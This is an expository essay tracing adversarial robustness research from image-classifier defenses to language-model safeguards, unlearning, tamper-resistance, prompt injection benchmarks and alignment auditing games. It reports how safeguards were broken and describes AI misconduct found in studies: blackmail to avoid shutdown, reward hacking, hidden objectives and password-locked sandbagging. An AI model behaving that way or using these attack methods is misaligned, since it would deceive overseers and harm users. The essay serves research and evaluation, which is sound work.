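Suppose the original classifier chooses the top class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. The smoothed answer then cannot change for any alteration with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Ninety per cent of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1,

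R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The reason is that moving the image by a distance d shifts each class's position on the bell curve by at most d/σ. With σ = 0.5, a distance of 0.64 gives a shift of at most 0.64/0.5 = 1.28. In the worst case, the top class's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the runner-up's rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so they tie. At any shorter distance, the top class is still ahead.

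Averaging over the random choices defeated random resizing and padding, but it does not help against smoothing, because the robustness proof for smoothing is already about the average. That proof holds no matter what the attacker knows or how long they search.

The guaranteed radius is small. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers uniform changes of just under 3/255. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, the classifier would have to choose the top class for about 99.97% of the noisy copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a typical ImageNet input, a change of that size alters each value by about a third of one brightness step.

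The defender also has to estimate the probabilities by running the classifier, up to 100,000 times per image in the experiments, and accepts a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. It guarantees only that images similar to the one the defender receives get the same answer, and an attacker may already have altered that image. Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein exploited this in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020). Their Shadow Attack is not restricted by the ℓ2 limit. It makes large but smooth changes, similar in all three color channels, so that the lighting seems to have shifted slightly. The altered image is so far inside a wrong class that the classifier gives nearly all its noisy copies the same wrong label. The defense then returns that label with a certificate of robustness, sometimes a stronger one than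 natural images receive.

The attack does not contradict the proof, which covers only changes inside the radius. It breaks only the looser idea that a certificate marks an image as safe. Someone who receives an image and a certificate cannot tell how far the image is from the original without knowing the original.

### Broken defenses that passed review

Defenses with faulty evaluations continued to appear at leading conferences, although reviewers could have drawn on the 2019 guidelines, the 2020 case studies and AutoAttack. In 2022, Francesco Croce, Sven Gowal and colleagues examined nine defenses that adjust the input or the network during classification. None was much more robust than the fixed model it started from, and some were less robust.

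AI-Guardian appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. Its designers claimed 98% accuracy under attack, but Carlini reduced that to 8%. He worked out the attacks himself, and GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from his instructions.

The same conference accepted Sabre, by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, in 2024. Sabre filters an image's frequencies to remove the attacker's changes, then reconstructs the image before classifying it. When Carlini ran the attack that came with the code, the model's accuracy went up. This showed that the attack wasn't working properly, since an attack can always leave an image unchanged and so should never raise accuracy. He found a mistake in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to about 5% or less.

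The designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. Carlini found a mistake there too, and changing one more line of code removed the benefit. After he published his analysis, they changed the defense again, and he got around that change by disabling a single line during the attack. The exchange resembles Schneier's story of the client who kept repairing a homemade cipher. The changes also leave readers unsure which defense they are judging, because the version under discussion was no longer the one that reviewers had accepted.

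Some designers test their defenses better. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies AI agents that read web-shop pages containing altered images. Against an attacker unaware of the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. The evaluation also included an attacker that used BPDA and averaged over the noise, techniques that Athalye and colleagues introduced to break other people's defenses. Against this attacker, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The samples were small, but the drops are much larger than the uncertainty.

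### Testing the attack

Roland Zimmermann, Wieland Brendel and colleagues found a way to tell a faulty attack from a sound defense in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They change the defended network slightly so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the defense designer's attack on it. If the attack still fails to find adversarial examples, it is faulty.

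To make this work, they keep the network's inner layers, including whatever the defense does there, and replace only the final layer. They draw many slightly altered copies of each image well inside the perturbation budget and at least one near its edge. They then train the new final layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and any copy near the edge in another. Each copy near the edge is a known adversarial example within the budget, so a competent attack ought to find it or another that works as well.

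The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defenses passed it. A designer could have run the test before submitting the paper, without an outside attacker or a new idea for breaking the defense.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the new final layer poses a simpler problem than the original one. An attack that solves it may still be optimizing the wrong objective on the original network. Even so, the test would have flagged most of these thirteen evaluations, and reviewers can ask for it as easily as they ask for AutoAttack.

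### AI agents as attackers

AI agents might do some of the work of expert attackers if those experts are scarce, and AutoAdvExBench measures how well they can do it. The agent receives a defense's code, optionally the paper, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered images that stay within the budget. The benchmark has 51 real defense implementations, from the 46 papers whose code ran, and 24 simplified ones that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin had written as student exercises.

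A program can score the result by checking the size of each change and running the classifier. Carlini and colleagues count a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was on unaltered images. The agent may use any method and any number of attempts.

In the version of March 2025, the best agent on real defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. Its progress through the task shows where it got stuck:

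| Stage | Defenses that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier correctly | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 of the 51 defenses before it could begin an attack, mostly because it could not get complicated research code into a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. Where the gradients existed but were misleading, the agent did not recognize the problem. Giving it a published paper describing a successful attack on the defense made little difference. The models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense to run.

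By the time the work appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, the scores had risen. Carlini and colleagues reported these results:

| Attacker | Real defenses broken | Simplified defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two single models performed almost equally on the exercises, but one broke more than twice as many real defenses as the other. Most of this difference came from the untidy code of the real defenses, since the exercises contain the same kinds of fault in code that is easy to read.

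A perfect score may be impossible. The network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, so its accuracy would have to fall below 43.7% to count as broken, and AutoAttack reduces it only to 44.0%. The benchmark deliberately includes few defenses of this type, but any that work will lower the score. Other factors could inflate the score. Some of the defenses already had published breaks, which the models might have seen in training, and Carlini and colleagues warn that their copies of some defenses may be weaker than the originals.

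These scores come from models that are well over a year old, and their most common failure was in ordinary programming, where agents have improved quickly. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that did a related task, inventing attacks on language models, without human involvement. They proposed an algorithm, tested it and built on the results. Against one safety model, their best attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on new requests, compared with at most 50% for more than thirty existing methods. Agents attacking image defenses get the same quick, exact feedback, so current agents could probably score far above 37%.

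Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 argument against automated evaluation applies less well to such agents than to a fixed list of attacks. An agent that reads a defense's code and designs an attack to suit it is doing what they asked human evaluators to do, and the benchmark shows that agents could already do this for some real defenses in 2025. Agents could help most with the hundreds of defenses that no expert has had a reason to examine. But an agent's failure to break a defense doesn't prove that the defense is secure, just as a person's failure wouldn't, and in 2025 agents often failed only because they could not get the code to run.

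## 2023 to 2026: the same practice applied to language-model safeguards

From about 2023, many researchers who had attacked image classifiers turned to language models. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have proposed many further safeguards. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may achieve little. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many of the image defenses.

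### An image classifier and a language model compared

Everyone can agree that an attack on an image classifier succeeded if it changed the image by no more than 8/255 and the classifier gave the wrong answer. Success is harder to judge for some attacks on language models. If a developer says that a model will not help anyone build a bomb, and an attacker gets it to write a page of vague chemistry, the attack succeeded only if the instructions would work. Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge find this hard to determine.

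The attacker's limits are also unclear. Image researchers needed a perturbation budget because a classifier that answers "dog" is correct if someone has replaced the cat with a dog. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the user typed, so researchers usually set no limit on the input. Some successful attacks are then trivial, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text the user already has, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

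Finding attacks is harder because text is not continuous. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and follow the gradient, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". There is also no formula for harm that an attacker could maximize. Rando and colleagues describe automated searches as close to random and say that human experts find the strongest attacks. These problems also make defenses harder to design, since adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack to train against, and proofs like those for randomized smoothing need a limit on the input. However, the evidence that people do better dates from 2024, and the AI agents described in *Claudini* have since invented automated attacks stronger than the existing ones.

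A program can evaluate an image defense by counting wrong labels, but researchers evaluating a language-model safeguard usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them. A safeguard that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Researchers also need to measure usefulness, since a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. This is just as hard, because no single test covers everything people use a language model for.

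Companies that run language models on their own computers also change the models, or the filters around them, without notice. If an attack works in March and fails in June, outsiders can't repeat the March experiment, and they can't tell whether the company made the model more robust or blocked that one attack. By contrast, the network that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 still gives the same answers, so later researchers could measure it again with better attacks.

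### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of a single training example, such as one patient's record, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen it. Exact methods for this exist for small classifiers. With language models, researchers try to remove a whole subject, such as the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, while keeping ordinary biology. The subject may be spread over countless documents, and training a second model without them for comparison costs too much. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the unwanted behaviour should ideally not return when someone tries to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, or after a little further training.

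The leading method in 2024 was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains a model so that its internal values become noise when it processes text on a dangerous subject. Its designers tested it on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose 1,273 biology questions test expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for weapon designs. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. On one model, RMU lowered accuracy on these questions from 64.4% to 29.9% and reduced a general-knowledge score by only one point.

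Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only hid it. They counted unlearning as a failure if anyone could recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by retraining the model on data almost unrelated to the subject. A model cannot learn about dangerous viruses from ten passages that do not mention them, so any knowledge of them it regains must already have been in its weights.

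They compared RMU with another unlearning method, negative preference optimization (NPO), and with training the model to refuse questions on the subject. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Only the input text changed | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Internal values changed while the model runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
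| Retrained on ten harmless passages | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

All three models recovered completely with 1,000 harmless passages. RMU was therefore no more durable than refusal training, although designers had proposed unlearning as the stronger alternative. NPO was somewhat more durable, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by six points.

Whether this was a break depends on which of RMU's claims is being tested. RMU's designers had assumed an attacker without access to the weights, and had themselves reported that retraining on the dangerous material undid the method. Most of the results in the table therefore fall outside their threat model, as Łucki and colleagues acknowledge. The results show that the knowledge was still in the model, but they don't refute the claim about attackers who can only send questions. The result for changed input text comes closer to a break, because the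 designers had reported that an automated search for such inputs failed. The search succeeded once Łucki and colleagues adapted it to RMU, though they needed the weights to run it.

The recovered scores are also a poor measure of how useful the model would be to a criminal. An RMU model writes gibberish when a dangerous subject comes up, and some attacks restored its multiple-choice accuracy but not its ability to hold a conversation. When the model did converse again, its answers were often wrong.

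### Models meant to resist retraining

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further. The developer cannot monitor this or take the model back, and the effect of ordinary refusal training disappears after a few steps of fine-tuning. In 2024 two groups claimed to have built safeguards that last longer.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions towards random noise. The protected model still refused more than 90% of the harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers.

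Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted adversarial training to the problem. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of ( λ₁ · average over attacks a of L₁(a(θ)) + λ₂ · L₂(θ) )

Here a(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack. L₁ is low if the model still lacks the dangerous knowledge after the attack, L₂ is low if the model remains useful, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. The formula resembles the contest that Mądry and colleagues described, but the attacker changes weights instead of pixels, and the formula averages over a sample of attacks rather than using the worst case.

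Each simulated attack lasted 64 steps, but the protection seemed to hold against much longer attacks. Over 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the unprotected model. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. These are the corrected figures. The first version of the paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

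Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested RepNoise and TAR on the models their designers had released. They chose these safeguards because both groups of designers had stated their threat models clearly, and they mostly used attacks that the designers claimed their safeguards could resist. In these tests, a safeguard counted as broken if fine-tuning restored the harmful answers or dangerous knowledge to roughly the level of the unprotected model.

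Qi and colleagues found failures in two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, by repeating the designers' own tests. Fine-tuning normally presents the examples in random order, but the RepNoise code had fixed the order. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the most harmful result was almost the same as for an unprotected model. They also repeated three attacks on TAR. Its designers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third reached about 45% accuracy. Over five runs, each attack reached more than 60% at least once.

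The designers' figures fell within the range of the new results, so the designers had measured correctly but seen only part of the variation. An attacker can repeat the fine-tuning and keep the best result. Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged in an appendix that RepNoise was very sensitive to the random seed, the number that determines the shuffling and other random choices. They gave this as their reason for leaving averages over several seeds out of the main paper.

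Averaging over attacks had also made TAR look stronger. Of the original 28 attacks, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning on one dataset. A more efficient form of fine-tuning largely defeated TAR even in the designers' tests, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 70%, the average is about 28%, but an attacker who uses either of those two recovers the full 70%.

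The first TAR model also had a simpler weakness. It scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the training text meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained much of the material they were trying to remove. They cleaned the data and trained a second model without this weakness, but Qi and colleagues found that it reacted badly to harmless biology questions.

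Tamirisa and colleagues also discovered that a software library had been replacing their random seeds with a default one, so every shuffling order in their tests had already occurred in training. They now describe the protection as consistent for about 500 steps and variable after that. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results refute the original claim but do not directly test the narrower one. The repair was much more open than the changes to the image defense Sabre, because Tamirisa and colleagues explained what they had changed and both models stayed public for others to compare.

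A limited claim of this kind can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a given set of tools for 15 minutes. A stated number of fine-tuning steps could work like a perturbation budget if the designer also specifies which kinds of fine-tuning are permitted.

### Later safeguards for open models

Some designers have started to check whether their results vary with the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a newer safeguard, BECON, with RepNoise. In one test with three seeds, RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON had 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. With only the first seed, RepNoise would have appeared better. The paper's main results for open-weight models still come from a single seed, and the designers repeated only the two tests in which RepNoise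 had scored better.

Other researchers have questioned the focus on fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known attacks that do not involve harmful retraining. These raised success rates on three benchmarks from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Tamirisa and colleagues had excluded attacks through the input from their threat model, so this does not refute their claims for TAR, but someone who wants dangerous help will use whichever attack works. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also presented at ICML in 2026, makes the same argument about people who run a model on their own computers and can interfere with it with fewer resources than retraining requires.

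*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the data before the model first trains on it. Harmless fine-tuning defeated RMU, RepNoise and TAR by bringing back hidden knowledge, but if the filter works, the model has none to bring back. The overview *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this the biggest advance so far but describes the remaining barriers to an attacker as "frighteningly low".

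### Which conditions carried over

These re-evaluations worked much like the earlier ones on images. The designers had published specific claims and released their weights, and several of the critics were the same people. Carlini helped test RepNoise and TAR, and Tramèr and Rando helped test RMU. Rando and colleagues compare six areas of research on attacking language models and list reproducibility as a problem in all but two, unlearning and resistance to fine-tuning. The WMDP questions also have right answers, so for RMU and TAR nobody had to argue about what counted as harm.

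Designers have tested many other safeguards without these advantages. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of twelve published safeguards failed against attackers who adapted to them. A break can therefore still show that a safeguard is weaker than its designers said. But researchers no longer have a common scale like RobustBench's, because a conversation has no equivalent of a perturbation budget.

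Carlini and Rando now work at Anthropic and Nasr at OpenAI, so some of the people best qualified to test commercial models work for companies that sell them.

### Three objections

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. One is that researchers have finally begun to study real security. On this view, everyone knew that small pixel changes were a simplification, and the problems may look harder now only because researchers have mostly chosen not to invent equally artificial limits for text. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even when nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, though, they want small, formal problems, and they doubt that researchers who cannot solve those will solve the larger ones.

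The history of image defenses supports them only in part. A fixed budget made progress measurable, but Gilmer and colleagues had found that this progress did not carry over to other kinds of attack. Progress on a well-defined problem for language models might be limited in the same way.

Another objection, that several weak layers of protection may be enough, is strongest if the layers fail independently. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But an attacker who knows about the filters will look for an input that passes all of them, and their failures may overlap. Combining image detectors had added little security in 2017.

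Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have clearly protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't test these systems rigorously because they are complicated and partly secret. They point out that keeping researchers from examining other systems has led to serious security failures. Kerckhoffs' rule similarly supports letting outsiders examine how a system works.

The third objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true in general but distinguish between the average attack and the worst one. Most models still produce harmful answers under some attack, and a rare success matters more as models become more capable. The paper shows that progress is hard to measure, but not that there has been none, so its argument is more cautious than its title.

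### Strong models or weak attacks

Some of the best evidence for the third objection comes from a test of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or message that an agent will read. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, February 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands, with 560 combinations of task and planted instruction. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the planted instruction, so a program can score it without judging harm.

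| Model | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 3.0% |

The three newer models, all from 2025, had no added safeguard. The standard attack succeeded in more than a third of cases against GPT-4o, so the test can detect a vulnerable model. Li and colleagues then designed attacks by hand for the test's scenarios, which raised the success rate by at most about two percentage points.

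They attribute this mainly to weak attacks. The newer models have probably trained on the best-known attack templates, so a low score on those may show only that the models recognize them. Li and colleagues write that research on attacks has fallen well behind research on defenses. In their survey of recent papers at leading conferences, 79% of the work was on defenses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark in which the attacker is a language model that changes its approach after seeing how its target responds. When they counted only the first turn, the attacker succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. Tests with a fixed set of attacks give the attacker no chance to learn from such failures.

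The newer models are very likely better at resisting ordinary attacks, because the same standard attack succeeded far less often against them than against GPT-4o. It is much less certain whether they would resist a determined attacker. Li and colleagues report their adaptive attack only for the three newer models. Running it on GPT-4o, which is known to be vulnerable, would show whether it is stronger than the standard attack. Zimmermann and colleagues' test for image defenses relied on the same idea. Even a 3% success rate would matter in practice, since an attacker whose planted instruction reached 1,000 agents could expect to hijack about 30.

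*AgentDyn* also shows why a low attack success rate is not enough to recommend a safeguard. CaMeL, which Carlini and Tramèr helped to design, turns the user's request into a fixed program and strictly limits what the agent may do with outside data. It stopped every attack in the test but completed none of the tasks. Li and colleagues wrote every task so that the agent must change its plan along the way, which a fixed program cannot do. On an earlier benchmark, where only 6 of 97 tasks required such changes, CaMeL had stopped nearly all attacks and completed many tasks.

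## 2024 to 2026: whether alignment methods can be broken in public

An alignment method is a technique meant to give an AI model the intended goals and conduct, or to reveal that the model lacks them. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Carlini offered the history of image defenses as a warning to researchers who develop such methods. Researchers in his field had written about 9,000 papers in ten years and still could not get a classifier to do reliably what any five-year-old can do.

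### Carlini's warning

Defenses for image classifiers should have been easy to test. People have to find bugs in an ordinary program one by one, but anyone who can train a classifier can also attack it, because both tasks use gradients. Designers still published defenses that failed, and Carlini showed a recording of himself breaking one, Sabre, by changing a single character of code.

Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time, partly because they have no formula for harm that an attack could maximize. Attackers who want bomb-making instructions instead try to raise the probability that the answer begins with words like "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". This sometimes works, but when it fails, asking differently may still work. He feared that researchers would claim robustness without being able to define it, and that nobody could check their claims.

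Someone asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images, because it gives an attacker fewer possible inputs. He agreed that it might, but said he could judge an image defense in two days and did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

He therefore advised the audience not to choose a problem that is "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem". If a method is safe only when a model refuses dangerous requests however anyone words them, its designers have to solve adversarial examples as well as everything else. A plan to detect a misbehaving model and shut it down before it does serious damage might avoid this, unless it relies on a second model that the first can fool.

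### Models that supervise other models

Many alignment proposals rely on a second model, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). When developers train a model on human feedback, they usually first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. The main model can do this by giving good answers or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Because training reinforces both, it works much like an attack on the reward model, even though nobody intends one.

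FAR.AI rated several kinds of proposal by the main model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. It rated the risk as high for reward models and for schemes in which AI models help people supervise other models. It rated the risk as low to medium for tools that only audit a model, because the main model is not trained to satisfy them. Some pressure to exploit these tools remains if developers keep adjusting the training until the audit looks good. FAR.AI described these ratings as subjective.

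FAR.AI's best evidence that capable systems can be exploited came from the board game Go. Researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. They chose Go because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. It preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper systems can be fooled.

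The Go result shows that a determined search can find a weakness, but not that ordinary training would find a similar one in a reward model. FAR.AI acknowledged that the "adversary" in training may be a fairly stupid process. But reward models do get exploited in practice, often enough that researchers have a name for it, reward hacking.

### Whether a failed attack rules out accidents

Most alignment researchers worry less about attackers than about models that go wrong on their own. Carlini argued that attacks are informative about this too. If someone trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do it, then the model will not do it by chance either, because the attacker could have used any input that would have come up by chance.

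The logic is sound for an attacker who can search every situation the model might meet and who never overlooks a failure. Real attackers can search only some situations, and they miss some failures. Many attacks on image defenses failed even though adversarial examples existed. One of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018 was random search finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack had missed.

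The attacker must also search among the right kind of inputs. A tester who only chats with a model will learn little about what it does when it can send email and run programs.

If a model does something harmful in one of every million ordinary tasks, a company that runs a billion tasks can expect about a thousand such incidents. Someone who tests 10,000 tasks at random would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one. A skilled attacker may do much better, but only by looking in the right place. Random testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate, which a failed attack can't do. If 10,000 random tasks produce no failure, the failure rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 3 in 10,000.

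A successful attack refutes a claim about the worst case, but it does not show how often the failure would happen without an attacker. For example, someone has to choose pixel changes carefully to make a classifier label a photograph of a cat "guacamole".

### Training for good conduct

The people who broke image defenses had a fixed model to attack, a claim they could disprove, agreed limits on how they could change the images, and results that anyone could check. Alignment methods vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

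Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model behaved badly in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

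| Extra training | Misconduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on this test, but they differed in a broader automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran, which covered other kinds of misconduct. Training on cases resembling the test did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The model trained to give advice did best, with only one twenty-eighth as much training material. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations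 it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

Uesato and colleagues had described this problem for image defenses in 2018, noting that a designer can make one attack fail without making the model safer. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it hides misconduct from the test without removing much of it.

Anthropic's researchers found this flaw themselves, with a second test that the training had not targeted. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the work, because the experimental models and the training system belong to Anthropic. Alignment also has no equivalent of a perturbation budget, because developers want a model to behave well in every situation it may meet, and nobody has listed those situations. Kutasov and colleagues claim only lower rates on their own tests, and they say they cannot rule out scenarios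 in which Claude would take harmful action.

### Auditing for planted flaws

Testers can make up for the lack of a right answer by planting one. In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The game tests the audit method, and a model whose flaw goes unnoticed counts as a break of that method. In their test for image defenses, Zimmermann and colleagues likewise planted adversarial examples to see whether an attack could find them.

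Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, which can't be used to test anyone who already knows its objective.

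Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent and building many more models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent questions a model, may use one extra tool, and ends with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges that one of the guesses is right.

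| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also reports from Petri, a program that stages test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Also a tool that pushes the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Also a tool that forces many different openings onto the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also a tool that makes the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
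| Also a tool that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. With image classifiers, the attacker's greatest advantage was access to the model's internals. Tools that examine a language model's internals helped the agent somewhat on the easier models and slightly hurt it on the harder ones. This was partly because the agent often ignored good evidence or followed false leads, so a more capable agent might get more from the same tools.

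Results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anyone who tested an auditing tool only on the easy group would have been badly misled, like the designers who tested image defenses only on MNIST.

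The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used stricter rules in a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, some of which performed worse than they could unless the input contained a password. The password had to raise a sandbagging model's score by at least 10 points on some test, to prove that it was holding back. The red team could give the other models odd behaviors to attract suspicion. A blue team had 160 hours to identify the sandbaggers, and then another 80 in which it could also retrain the models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that any other model was, and a referee had to find its evidence clear enough.

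The blue team lost, and reading transcripts did not expose the models that had learned to sandbag by imitating a weaker model's answers. The odd habits also made models that were not sandbagging look as if they were. Retraining on one correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

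These games come closest to the public breaking of image defenses. Both groups released their models, the auditors work under stated limits, their answers can be checked against a written key, and anyone can try a new method on the same models. But the games cannot show whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make their flaws too easy to find. Taylor and colleagues note that a model deliberately trained to underperform may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident.

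### Measurable failures in small open models

Some kinds of misconduct already have public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten such kinds, including deception, sycophancy and following planted instructions, and had AI agents look for training methods that reduce them in small models that anyone can download.

The scoring made it hard to improve one number at the expense of the rest. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

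closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8, when 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at a time, and their score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap they closed. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0. On another benchmark, which was hidden from the agents throughout, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests, which agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found.

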